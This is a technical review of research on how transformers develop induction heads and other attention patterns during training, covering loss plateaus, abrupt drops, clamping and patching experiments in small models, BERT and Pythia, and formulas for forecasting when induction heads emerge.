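In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues tracked 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text for prediction, as the loss at the 50th token of a passage minus the loss at the 500th. Early in training the difference was below 0.15 nats (units of the natural logarithm). Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens it rose to roughly 0.4 nats and stayed there. At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the right token 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

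Induction heads formed in the same window. Olsson and colleagues identified them by testing heads on repeated random tokens. An induction head had to attend to the token that followed the current one last time and raise that token's score. The training loss also began to fall faster for a while, the only time this happened in the run. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" after the name had already appeared, but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" before.

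Models with one layer showed no such change. Olsson and colleagues then altered the architecture so that each position's key, the vector that other positions are compared with, could include part of the previous token's key. This supplies the information that a previous-token head would otherwise provide. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and models with two or more layers acquired it earlier. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

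The evidence for large models is weaker because it is mostly correlational and some of the runs had only 15 checkpoints. Olsson and colleagues concede that the models may have learned at this point to combine layers in general, which would produce other mechanisms at the same time as induction heads.

### How gradient descent finds the previous token

In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) proved that the first layer can learn where to attend. In their task, each token depends on at most one earlier token, its parent. The pattern of parents, called the causal graph, is the same in every sequence, but the probabilities that link a token to its parent change from sequence to sequence. If every token's parent is the token before it, the sequence is a Markov chain, and the solution is an induction head.

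Nichani and colleagues' simplified transformer has two trainable matrices. The first-layer matrix holds an attention score for every pair of positions and starts at zero. The second-layer matrix compares tokens and starts as a small multiple β₀ of the identity matrix, so the second layer slightly favours matching tokens from the start. They train the first layer alone, then the second layer alone.

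During the first stage, the score for each candidate parent grows at a rate proportional to β₀ and to a measure of dependence between the two positions. For the true parent, this measure equals the χ² mutual information, which is zero for independent tokens and rises with their dependence. Information cannot increase as it passes along a chain, so the measure is no higher for any other position. The true parent's score therefore grows fastest, until that parent receives nearly all the attention.

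A chain of two symbols illustrates the calculation. Suppose half of all sequences repeat the last symbol with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. The correlation ρ between neighbours is then 0.8 or −0.8. If the first layer copies the token k places back, the second layer retrieves tokens that came k places after the current symbol. Their correlation with that symbol is ρ^k, and the correct answer's is ρ. The signal for looking k places back is therefore the average of ρ^(k+1):

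| Places back | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 0 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.26 |

One place back is best, and at even distances the two kinds of sequence cancel out.

After both stages, the loss exceeds its lowest possible value by an amount that shrinks as a power of the sequence length, except for sequences with unusual branching. The model also works with transition probabilities unlike those in training. When Nichani and colleagues trained all the weights of a two-layer model, the weights took the same form as in the simplified one. When each token had two or three parents, each first-layer head learned a different parent, though they did not prove this.

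The proof fixes the order of training and needs a nonzero β₀, because the first layer would otherwise receive no gradient. In ordinary training, the second layer's first partial match has to develop without this setup, so the proof does not explain when an induction head appears.

### From single tokens to pairs

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, followed ordinary training on Markov chains with two or three symbols and new random transition probabilities for every sequence. The best prediction after symbol i is

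(times j has followed i + 1) / (times any symbol has followed i + number of symbols)

With three symbols, if B has occurred four times and C followed it three of those times, C should get a probability of 4/7. An induction head that averages over all earlier matches can supply these counts.

A transformer with two attention layers learned to predict symbols in stages. It first gave all symbols equal probability, then predicted each symbol by its frequency in the sequence. After a long plateau, it quickly switched to using counts of symbol pairs, which a one-layer transformer never learned to do. When each symbol depended on the previous two, a model with three heads per layer went through four stages, starting with equal probabilities and then using counts of single symbols, pairs and finally triples.

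To explain the order, Edelman and colleagues calculated the first gradient steps for a simplified model with two symbols, a matrix that compares symbols in the second layer, and one first-layer weight for each distance. All the weights start at constant values. After one step, the comparison matrix has grown about four times as much for matching symbols as for different ones, while the distance weights mostly favour the current symbol. The weight for one place back becomes the largest only in the second step, when the second layer already favours matches. The weights for other odd distances grow too, as in the two-symbol example, although they don't help in the final solution. They also found this odd-distance pattern in transformers shortly before the second drop in loss.

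They also trained transformers on chains in which all symbols are equally frequent in the long run, so that counting single symbols does not help. These models learned to count pairs much faster, even when tested on the original chains. Learning to count single symbols therefore seems to delay learning to count pairs. In staircase parity targets, by contrast, the simpler terms help a network learn the harder ones. But changing the chains also changes the signal for pairs, so the experiment does not fully isolate the effect of the simple solution.

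### A model that reduces to three numbers

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of the timing. In its task, each sequence contains N item-label pairs followed by one of the items as a query, and the model must output that item's label. Items and labels are random vectors. Each item also carries a random position vector, and its label carries the same vector with the two halves swapped, so an attention head can learn to connect them.

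The model has two attention layers and a linear output layer. Each attention layer appends its output to the existing vector instead of adding the two, which keeps different pieces of information separate. With vectors of D numbers, the model has 28D² weights, or 28,672 for D = 32.

Muşat and colleagues prove that only 19 combinations of these weights ever change if all weights start at zero and each step uses the exact average gradient. Rotating all items and labels in the same way leaves the data distribution unchanged, so it leaves the average gradient unchanged too. Only multiples of the identity matrix are unchanged by every such rotation. A similar argument for position vectors also allows multiples of the matrix that swaps their halves. Each block of weights therefore either stays at zero or is described by one or two numbers. Of the 19 numbers, 3 are in the first attention layer,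 12 in the second and 4 in the output layer, whatever the size of D or N.

In simulations, three of the 19 became much larger than the rest, and together they form an induction head:

- α makes each label attend to the item before it.
- β makes the query attend to the label that has stored a matching item.
- γ passes the retrieved label to the output.

Training only these three numbers gave almost the same loss curve as training all the weights, but the loss dropped slightly earlier. The other 16 therefore do not seem to help the circuit form.

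Reddy (2024) had already proposed a three-parameter model in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning in an in-context classification task*. According to Muşat and colleagues, Reddy set the attention scores directly, with parameters that correspond to α, β and γ. Muşat and colleagues add a derivation of how gradient descent arrives at those parameters. The nonlinear functions in such a model are nested, because the second layer's softmax acts on scores that depend on the first layer's softmax.

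### Why the wait grows with the square of the context

To calculate the timing, Muşat and colleagues assume that all input vectors are perpendicular with length one and that the query always refers to the last pair. The last label then gives its own item a share of attention

p = e^α / (e^α + 2N − 2)

The query's score for this label is βp. With s = e^(βp), the label receives a share s/(s + 2N − 1) of the query's attention, and the loss is

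γ²(s² + 2N − 1)/(s + 2N − 1)² − 2γs/(s + 2N − 1) + 1

Gradient flow on this loss gives exact equations for the three numbers. For large N, and as long as attention in both layers is still spread widely, they simplify to

dγ/dt = (1 − γ)/N

dβ/dt = γ·e^α/(2N²)

dα/dt = β·dβ/dt

The output weight γ can start growing immediately, because uniform attention already returns a mixture that contains a small amount of the right label. It reaches one half after about 0.7·N units of time. The growth rate of β has two factors of 1/N, one because the untrained first layer stores only a small trace of the right item in the label, and the other because the query spreads its attention over all 2N positions. The first-layer weight α cannot grow until β has, because a better copy of the item doesn't help while the second layer isn't using it.

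The last equation gives α = β²/2. Attention and the learned mapping are related in the same way in the task with one relevant token, but the rate there is proportional to one over the sequence length, while here it is proportional to one over the square of the sequence length. When γ is close to 1, substituting for α gives dβ/dt = e^(β²/2)/(2N²). Under this equation, β would become infinite at time √(2π)·N², or about 2.5·N², so doubling the number of pairs makes the plateau about four times as long.

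For N = 100, the exact equations give approximately these values:

| Time | What has happened | Loss, as a share of its start |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | γ reaches ½ | 99.6% |
| 9,700 | β reaches ½ | 99.5% |
| 17,200 | α reaches ½ | 99.5% |
| 24,000 | the last label gives 4% of its attention to its item | 99.4% |
| 25,000 | both attention patterns are in place | close to 0% |

Muşat and colleagues say that a number has emerged when it reaches ½. They prove that γ always emerges first, in time of order N, followed by β and then α, both in time of order N². By their definition, the induction head is complete at about time 17,200, but the loss does not drop until around 25,000. Both times grow with N², so the choice of threshold does not affect the scaling.

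Their simulations also approached the quadratic law as N grew. The exponent of 2 is close to the 2.25 that Zucchet and colleagues measured for associative recall, but that experiment used Adam and four layers, so the agreement may be partly accidental. The proof also depends on the query referring to the last pair. If it referred to an earlier pair, untrained first-layer attention would also leave traces of the queried item in later labels, and the second layer would have to distinguish the correct label from the later ones.

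### Holding parts of the circuit fixed

Muşat and colleagues isolate the circuit by simplifying the model. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues instead keep a small transformer intact and control some of its activations throughout training, a method they call clamping. For example, they can give the model a perfect previous-token head from the start and see how long the rest takes to learn. They argue that this gives causal evidence, whereas Reddy's progress measures only show which quantities change together.

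Each sequence contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. The labels were chosen at random from five for each sequence, so the model had to look up the answer in the sequence itself. The model had two attention layers with eight heads each. It soon reached 50 per cent accuracy by giving equal probability to the two labels in the sequence. After a plateau, accuracy rose quickly to 99.99 per cent.

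Several induction heads formed, though one would have been enough. The strongest reached 98 per cent accuracy alone, and the others together did about as well without it. Each second-layer head could also learn the task when it was the only one active during training, but the loss then dropped later. Extra heads therefore made the drop come sooner here, unlike in the experiments of Zucchet and colleagues.

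For the clamping experiments, Singh and colleagues kept only the strongest induction head:

| What they clamped | Loss curve while the model learned the rest |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Almost the same |
| The whole first-layer operation | A plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 steps |
| The copying of the label to the output | A short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
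| The first layer and the copying | Close to a plain exponential decline |
| The first layer and the matching | A plain exponential decline |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three subcircuits cause the abrupt drop in loss: one in the first layer that stores the previous token, and two in the second layer, which match the query to that stored token and copy the label. When the other two subcircuits are already in place, matching and copying each improve without a marked plateau. The same happens in the toy model they use to motivate the experiment, a product of three vectors, when two of the vectors are held at their final values.

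How quickly the model learns each part depends on a different property of the data. More kinds of character slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while more labels greatly slowed copying but not matching. Both changes delayed the drop in the full model, and only the clamped runs showed that the causes differed.

### One drop or several, and which part is slowest

Singh and colleagues' three subcircuits correspond closely to α, β and γ, but the two papers differ on the importance of copying. In the three-number model, γ grows early and adds almost nothing to the wait, whereas in the clamped transformer, copying can determine when the drop comes. Much of this difference comes from the tasks. Muşat and colleagues use fixed label vectors, so a single number is enough to copy any label. Singh and colleagues train the label embeddings, and their transformer has to connect each label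 with its own output. Their sequences also contain only two pairs, so attention is never spread thinly. A long context slows the learning of the matching and the first layer, while a large set of labels slows the learning of copying.

The number of visible drops in the loss also depends on the task. In each of these experiments, the model first learns something from an average over the context, then learns to look up the right token. When two of five possible labels appear in the sequence, the average lowers the loss from ln 5 (1.61) to ln 2 (0.69). In the model of Muşat and colleagues, the average removes only 1/(2N) of the loss, which is too little to see in a plot when N is large. In a Markov chain with two or three symbols, the symbol frequencies are informative enough to produce a separate stage. Olsson and colleagues saw a single bump because their loss curve also averages over everything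 else a language model learns.

Results conflict on whether the average helps. For Edelman and colleagues it is a distraction, but in the three-number model β has no gradient until γ has learned to pass on the average. One likely reason for the difference is that their simplified model has no output weights to train, so its second layer receives a useful gradient immediately. But their full transformers have these weights and still learned faster without the single-symbol signal. An experiment that varied this signal and clamped the copying could show whether the average speeds up learning in one part of the circuit while slowing it in another.

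The papers agree more closely on the order in which the two attention layers learn. In the calculations of Edelman and colleagues and of Muşat and colleagues, the second layer begins to match before the first layer learns to attend to the previous token. Nichani and colleagues train the first layer first, but this works only because they start the second layer with a partial match.

### A jump in the amount of data

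All these plateaus occur over training time. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (June 2026) instead studies how the previous-token head depends on the number of training sequences, P. Its model has one attention head and must output the previous token at every position in a sequence of independent random tokens. The paper uses Bayesian statistics to calculate which attention pattern is most probable after training, given P sequences and a prior that favours small weights. This is an equilibrium calculation, so it predicts where training should end but not how long it takes.

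The calculation reduces the whole attention matrix to two numbers, the amount of attention spread evenly over all positions and the amount given to the previous token. The most probable attention pattern minimises the sum of two penalties, one for errors on the data and one for large weights. The penalty for errors matters more as the amount of data grows.

In linear attention, a head can also ignore the context entirely, which is the best solution when there is very little data. As P grows, attention spread evenly over the context appears, increasing continuously from zero. The calculated threshold for this change is about 23 sequences, but in experiments it occurs near 100. Attention to the previous token then increases gradually, from around 300 to 400 sequences.

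Softmax attention weights always add up to one, so attention is even by default and only the amount of copying can vary. The penalty on large weights makes intermediate patterns a poor compromise. With 25 positions, raising the previous token's score to 2 gives it 24 per cent of the attention, and raising it to 4 gives it 69 per cent. The penalty grows with the square of the score, so it quadruples between these two settings. When noise is strong, the benefit grows roughly with the square of the attention share, so it increases almost ninefold. The objective therefore has two minima, one near even attention and one with strong copying. The jump at about 300 sequences happens because the copying minimum becomes the lower one.

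Models trained with Adam closely matched both predictions, as did models sampled with a noisy form of gradient descent. The number of sequences needed for copying also varied with the task as predicted. For long sequences of length L, this number grows like L·(ln L)² with softmax attention and is nearly independent of the vocabulary size V. With linear attention, it grows like L^(3/2)·V^(1/2). The theory covers only one layer, and it is still unknown whether the jump would persist in a full induction circuit.

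Each point on these curves is a separate model that has finished training, so the curves, like jumps between model sizes, do not show whether the loss drops suddenly within a run. For example, linear attention had plateaus during training in the experiments of Zhang, Saxe and Latham, although its best solution for copying changes continuously as data are added. *Phase Transitions in Attention* concludes that the softmax jump gives no warning in observable quantities, but this conclusion applies to models trained on increasing amounts of data. In the three-number model, β and α grow throughout the plateau, so someone who measured them during a single run could see the circuit forming long before the loss fell.

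## What happens while the loss is flat, in small transformers and in Pythia

Researchers have also looked for hidden changes during the plateau in complete transformers, first on small algorithmic tasks and then in the Pythia language models. In most of these experiments, attention learns more slowly than the rest of the model, and supplying the right attention pattern shortens or removes the plateau.

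### Repeated outputs and nearly parallel vectors

Gopalani and Hu examined the loss plateau in a task where the model copies the first of sixteen numbers and then adds neighbouring pairs. The model soon learns to copy the first number, but at the other positions it tends to repeat the same answer. Within about 50 training steps, some 80 per cent of its outputs equal the next output. In correct answers only about 6 per cent do, because two neighbouring sums match only if the numbers they don't share are equal.

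The vectors inside the model become alike too. Gopalani and Hu compared the final vectors at different output positions, excluding the first, and found that their average cosine similarity rose to about 0.95. Vectors this similar lead to nearly the same prediction. The vectors are still distinct when they enter the attention layer and almost parallel when they leave it. If attention does not yet focus on particular positions, it adds almost the same mixture everywhere. This may explain why the vectors become so similar, but Gopalani and Hu leave the cause open.

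Repetition is also easy to learn. When the correct answer was the first number repeated sixteen times, the loss had no noticeable plateau. But the effect does not require repetition in the training data. In a task with running totals, neighbouring correct outputs never match. The model still used only a few distinct numbers early in training, and the similarity between its vectors rose to 0.8.

The model learned different partial solutions on other tasks. When adding numbers of up to four digits, it first learned the leading digit of the sum, which can only be 0 or 1. When rearranging a list into a given order, it first produced the right numbers in the wrong order. The plateau was very short for copying or reversing a list.

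Language models go through a similar phase. Gopalani and Hu had Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights generate eight tokens in reply to each of 100 test questions. The similarity between the final vectors rose from 0.4 to 0.65 before training to above 0.9 within a few steps. Many replies repeated a single token, such as a line break. In OLMo-2 7B, another open model, the similarity was 0.93 at step 150 and fell to 0.43 by step 600. A phase this early cannot by itself explain abilities that appear tens of thousands of steps later.

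### Supplying the right attention pattern

To test whether attention causes the plateau, Gopalani and Hu multiplied the model's attention to the correct positions by a constant during training. When they multiplied it by 10 from the start, the similarity between vectors peaked briefly at about 0.6, and the model learned the task sooner. When they multiplied it by 0.5 or 0.2, the repetition and the plateau lasted much longer. The model had no softmax and still plateaued, so vanishing softmax gradients cannot be the only cause, though a version with softmax took longer to learn.

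They also retrained the model with some parts frozen at their final values. When they froze the embeddings and the query-key weights, the remaining layers learned without a significant plateau. The plateau remained when they froze only the MLP, or only the embeddings and output layer. The attention pattern is therefore the bottleneck, but these results don't explain why gradient descent learns it slowly. One possible explanation is the dilution of attention over many tokens, which Zucchet and colleagues used to derive plateau lengths.

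An earlier study had found the same bottleneck in a larger model. In *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024) trained a version of BERT, a transformer that fills gaps using the context on both sides, to complete 7 × 7 tables of numbers with about 30 per cent of the entries hidden. Each table has rank 2, meaning all its rows are weighted sums of the same two rows, so the visible entries reveal a lot about the hidden ones.

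Until about step 15,000, the model copied the visible entries and output 0 for the hidden ones. When the researchers filled the hidden entries with 0.44, it copied 0.44. Its mean squared error on hidden entries was 0.224, almost exactly the 2/9 that results from always outputting 0. During the plateau, forcing every head to spread its attention evenly did not affect this error. In the finished model, the same change raised the error from 0.013 to 0.218. By then, many heads attended to entries in the same row or column, and the model depended on them to predict the hidden entries.

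Gopalani and colleagues then trained one type of component at a time, keeping all the others at their final values. The MLP layers and the token embeddings learned without a plateau. The attention layers had a plateau, but the longest was for the position embeddings, which the heads need to tell rows and columns apart. Their loss dropped just before step 40,000.

### Features that appear before the loss falls

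Attention to the right positions is a useful progress measure only if researchers know which positions are right. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked instead for the intermediate results that a standard algorithm would compute. They trained transformers on ten tasks, including binary arithmetic and graph search, in 18,544 runs. In six tasks, the best loss stayed flat or fell slowly as they increased computation, then dropped fast. Individual training runs had similar curves.

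They then fitted linear probes, which are simple classifiers or regressions that predict a chosen value from the model's internal vectors. In binary addition, for example, one probe predicted the carry bit. They used probes fitted to untrained models as a baseline. Several intermediate values, which Naidu and colleagues call quiet features, became readable before the loss fell.

Addition shows why such a feature may leave the loss unchanged. Each output bit except the last is the parity (the sum modulo 2) of two input bits and the carry. A model that has computed only the carry still predicts that output bit wrong half the time, just as it would in sparse parity if it used only a single bit. Naidu and colleagues likewise suggest that the loss stays flat because the model needs all the parts before it can answer correctly.

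To find out whether trained models use these features, they removed the direction that a probe had found from the model's vectors. The table compares the effect on accuracy with that of removing a random direction:

| Task | Feature removed | Difference in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits | Carry | −41.2 |
| Addition, 64 bits | Carry | −75.1 |
| Addition, 16 bits | Next bit of the first number | 0.0 |
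| Addition, 32 bits | Next bit of the first number | −92.7 |
| Breadth-first search, 11 nodes | Queue of nodes still to explore | −43.6 |
| Maximum subarray, 64 numbers | Whether the previous number is negative | −4.1 |

The trained models clearly depend on the carry, but this does not establish that learning the carry during the plateau led to the later drop in loss. At the largest amounts of computation, the probes for many quiet features became less accurate again, so a finished model may represent the carry differently from a model still on the plateau. In a 2025 version of the paper, Naidu and colleagues also report that features do not always appear in the order the algorithm computes them. Some appear together even though one depends on the other.

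### Abilities that appear suddenly in Pythia

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for a similar bottleneck in language models. They used Pythia models of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights), with ten training runs per size, each from a different random start. Each run has 154 checkpoints: one before training, one at each power of two from step 1 to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000.

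They tested four abilities, each with a single prompt that has one correct next token:

- **Copying:** a string appears in full, then again without its last token, which the model must supply.
- **In-context repetition:** the model must complete a word, such as "attention", that appeared earlier in the text.
- **Pattern completion:** the model must continue a numbered list.
- **Indirect object identification:** a sentence mentions Mary and John, then John gives something away, and the model must name Mary as the recipient.

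A run has acquired an ability if the correct token is the model's most likely prediction at the final checkpoint. The point of emergence is the first training step where the correct token is the most likely prediction. Baherwani and colleagues estimated it as the midpoint between the first successful checkpoint and the one before it. They found the first successful checkpoint by binary search, which works only if a model keeps an ability once it has it, and they checked that the models did.

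Larger models learned the abilities earlier on average, and more of their runs learned them. All ten runs at 160 and 410 million weights learned to copy, while some smaller models never did. This fits evidence in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) that the random start affects which abilities a model has after training. Runs of the same size also differed widely in when they learned to copy. The results link emergence during training with emergence as models get larger, because if larger models tend to learn an ability sooner, more of them will have learned it by the time training stops.

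The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. It reached about 0.6 in the example from *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly*, a post about the study. Probability is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring does not explain this jump.

### Copying later attention into an earlier checkpoint

Baherwani and colleagues then tested whether attention had been limiting the models. They ran a prompt through the first checkpoint with the ability and recorded every head's attention pattern. They ran the same prompt through the preceding checkpoint, but replaced one head's pattern with the one recorded for it at the later checkpoint. They left all the earlier checkpoint's weights unchanged, including those that determine what the head passes on.

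They repeated this for each head and ranked the heads by how much the probability of the correct token rose. They left out heads that had come to attend more to the first token from every position, a common pattern called an attention sink that gives little information about the task. Replacing the patterns of the 16 highest-ranked heads at once recovered most of the later checkpoint's performance. For copying, these heads included one that attended to the previous token and one that attended to the token to be copied, and the model needed both. For indirect object identification, one head moved most of its attention from "John" to "Mary".

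The earlier checkpoint could therefore already produce the right answer when given the right attention patterns. This agrees with the summing task, where the other layers learned quickly once attention was in place. But Baherwani and colleagues chose the heads by their effect on one prompt and then measured their combined effect on the same prompt, which probably exaggerates how much these heads matter in general. A stricter test would select heads on one prompt and replace their patterns on another.

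In seven runs of the 410-million-parameter model, two copying prompts shared on average about six of their 16 selected heads, compared with one or two by chance. In the run with the least overlap, they shared only two. Models also learned different prompts of the same task at different times. A jump on one prompt is therefore weaker evidence of a new general ability than a jump across many prompts.

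The result also doesn't show which weights had to change, because replacing the attention pattern bypasses all the weights that produce it. In an induction head, the second layer's attention pattern depends on what the first layer has copied. A change in the first layer's value-output weights can therefore alter that pattern even if the second layer's query-key weights stay the same.

For most of training, the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so a jump between two of them could have taken ten steps or nearly a thousand. The earlier checkpoint had also received almost as much training as the later one, so its other weights may have become ready only shortly before the jump. Copying the attention patterns into much earlier checkpoints could show whether attention was the bottleneck throughout the plateau.

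Gopalani and colleagues tried something similar over a longer interval in the matrix-completion model, but moved weights instead of attention patterns. They put the query, key and value weights from step 50,000 into the model from step 4,000. The error on hidden entries stayed at 0.225, probably because the position embeddings took on their final structure only after the drop, so the later attention weights received inputs they were not adapted to. The failure therefore does not contradict the Pythia result, where the earlier model received finished attention patterns.

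### Which attention patterns are hard to learn

Text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues used two synthetic tasks to study what makes a pattern hard to learn. One task, the sparse linear map, combines 16 sparse parity problems. The model receives a row of 16 cells, each 0 or 1, and must produce a second row of 16. Each output cell is the parity of three input cells, whose positions stay fixed throughout training.

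A one-layer transformer with eight heads learned the output cells abruptly, one by one, and the total loss fell in stages. One drop came between training steps 2,500 and 3,000, when two heads that had spread their attention almost evenly shifted it to the three input cells relevant to one output cell. The order and timing varied with the random start.

Baherwani and colleagues then added a constant to the attention scores of the relevant cells in every head. With this change, the model learned the whole map smoothly and almost immediately. Once attention is right, the MLP has little left to learn, because the sum of three cells can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and it only has to tell odd from even.

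The difficulty depended on the number of cells and the share that affected each output. With 8 cells, models learned every version of the task. With 16, they struggled when each output depended on about half of the cells. With 32, they almost never learned the task within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on a single cell or on all of them. The number of possible patterns may explain part of this, since there are 560 ways to choose three cells out of 16 and 12,870 ways to choose eight. When all the cells matter, the model's nearly even attention at the start of training is already close to the right pattern.

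The other task used cellular automata, in which a rule updates each cell in a row based on that cell and its two neighbours. Each training sequence contained 16 successive rows and followed one of 256 rules. A four-layer transformer had to infer the rule from earlier rows and apply it. The correct attention pattern was simple, since the model only needed to find three neighbouring cells in the previous row.

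The plateau still grew longer as rows got longer, and at 512 cells no model made any progress in 10,000 steps. When the model was given extra attention to the correct cells, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps, whatever the row length. The number of rules hardly affected the plateau, except where the whole task became too hard. So even at 512 cells, the transformer had enough capacity and data to begin learning, but without help it did not learn to attend to the right cells within 10,000 steps.

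### More heads, other architectures and other data

Adding attention heads lowered the final loss on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head has a separate chance of learning a pattern, so adding heads makes it more likely that at least one does. They also varied the number of heads while keeping the total width at 128. Even 128 heads of width 1 learned the linear map quickly, but heads that narrow were much slower on the cellular automata, probably because a head there also has to carry information about the rule.

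This partly conflicts with the result from Zucchet and colleagues' regression task, where more heads slightly lengthened the plateau. That task has only one token to find, whereas the linear map has sixteen separate patterns that can be divided among the heads. More layers did not help with the linear map. One layer was enough to learn it, but models with eight or twelve layers failed to do so in 10,000 steps. Deeper models did better on cellular automata with many rules.

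MLP-Mixer learned the linear map about ten times faster than the transformer, and with 32 cells it was the only architecture tested that made progress. It replaces attention with learned weights that combine positions regardless of what the tokens contain, which suits a task with fixed positions. It did worse than the transformer on the cellular automata, probably because it has to learn the same three-cell window separately for every position. Several other alternatives to attention, including Mamba and RWKV, did worse than the transformer on both tasks.

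Changing the training data may also make an ability appear earlier. Baherwani and colleagues trained models with 160 million weights on synthetic sequences, then on text for 5,000 steps. In-context repetition appeared earlier, even counting the training on synthetic sequences, but pattern completion did not consistently appear earlier. They used only four random starts, which is few when runs differ so much.

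Both synthetic tasks have patterns based on position. Baherwani and colleagues note that patterns based on content, such as those of induction heads, may behave differently. They also note that their Pythia results cover only simple abilities in models with fewer than a billion weights.

### Syntax in BERT

Most of these interventions supply or strengthen the right attention pattern, but Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, also tested the effect of keeping a pattern from forming while a language model trained. They trained 12-layer BERT models on books and Wikipedia. The loss dropped steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. At the start of the drop, some heads began to attend to words with a direct grammatical relation to the current word, such as the object of a verb. Soon afterwards, the models became much better at telling grammatical sentences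 from ungrammatical ones.

To test whether the attention pattern was necessary, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically related words. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three runs were:

| Attention between related words | Loss | Accuracy on grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
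| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

With the penalty in place throughout training, the sudden improvement in grammar did not occur. General damage to the model probably does not explain this, because the reward raised the loss even more without affecting grammar. This experiment gives stronger evidence about learning than removing a feature from a finished model does. Chen and colleagues point out that a network may fail when a feature is removed because it is sensitive to the disturbance, even if it could have learned the task without that feature. The same objection applies to the experiments on quiet features, though comparing with random directions partly answers it.

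Applying the penalty briefly improved the model slightly, but this advantage faded with longer training. Under the penalty, the loss had an earlier drop at around step 6,000, which Chen and colleagues attribute to an alternative strategy that normally competes with syntactic attention. When they lifted the penalty well before that drop, syntactic attention still appeared suddenly, and sooner than usual, but when they lifted it much later, the sudden rise no longer occurred. Lifting it during the drop gave the worst models.

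Rewarding syntactic attention made the loss lower early in training but much higher by step 100,000 than without it. In the summing task and the synthetic tasks of Baherwani and colleagues, extra attention to the right positions sped up learning because the model needed only those positions. In text, related words are one of many useful sources of information, and a model that must keep attending to them has less attention left for the rest.

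## Predicting when an ability will appear

The formulas for plateau length depend on four quantities: the strength of the signal, the length of the context, the starting overlap and the optimiser. To forecast an ability, someone has to know all four before the ability appears, and that is only partly possible:

| Quantity | Effect on the wait | Can a forecaster know it in advance? |
|---|---|---|
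| Signal strength | Inversely proportional in Ren and colleagues' formula | Only after identifying the pattern in the data that the ability relies on |
| Context length | Proportional with one relevant token, quadratic for an induction head | Yes, because the developer chooses it |
| Starting overlap | Anything from a logarithm to a power | Only if the feature has a known direction |
| Optimiser | Up to about a hundredfold between gradient descent and Adam | The choice is known, but its effect has to come from earlier runs |

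Starting overlap is the hardest to obtain because it requires a fixed, known direction, as in Ren and colleagues' task. A language model's embeddings change during training, and the direction that will later represent a feature does not exist at the start.

A forecaster can calculate how much uncertainty the random start adds. With an information exponent of 4, one feature and 100 neurons, Ren and colleagues' formula implies that the slowest tenth of random starts takes at least twice as long as the fastest tenth. With 10,000 neurons the factor is only about 1.4, because the largest of 10,000 random draws varies less than the largest of 100.

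### Forecasting induction heads from the training settings

The closest test of such a forecast in language models uses only settings the developer chooses. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained models with 50 to 350 million weights on a billion tokens of English web text, and also included six Pythia models with up to 7 billion weights. At each checkpoint they measured the heads' attention with Olsson and colleagues' test on repeated random tokens. They fitted three straight lines to the curve of these measurements and took the end of the flat first line as the point of emergence.

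A fit to 35 models gave

number of updates = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C the context length in tokens. Doubling the batch size lowers the number of updates by 23 per cent, and doubling the context length lowers it by 35 per cent. But each update then uses twice as many tokens, so the total number of tokens rises, by 55 and 30 per cent respectively. Model size made no detectable difference.

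The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986. This overstates the formula's accuracy, because both numbers include B·C as a factor, which ranged from about 500 to 2 million. In a stricter test, Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to 28 of the models and predicted the number of updates for the other seven. Across five such splits, the formula explained 77 to 93 per cent of the variation.

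They also trained six of the settings with three random starts each. The formula gives the following values for them:

| Batch size | Context length | Updates by the formula | Updates observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

The largest error is more than a third, whereas runs that differed only in their random start typically varied by 2 to 16 per cent, so most of the error comes from the formula, not chance. The formula also doesn't include the learning rate, which was the same for all the models Aoyama and colleagues trained themselves.

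The effect of context length seems to contradict Zucchet and colleagues, who found that longer sequences delay learning. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that a longer context supplies more tokens per update and more repeated word pairs, but also makes the right token harder to find. In ordinary text, the first two effects outweigh the third, though they seem to weaken in long contexts. In the table, going from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens reduced the observed number of updates by about 11 per cent, not 35.

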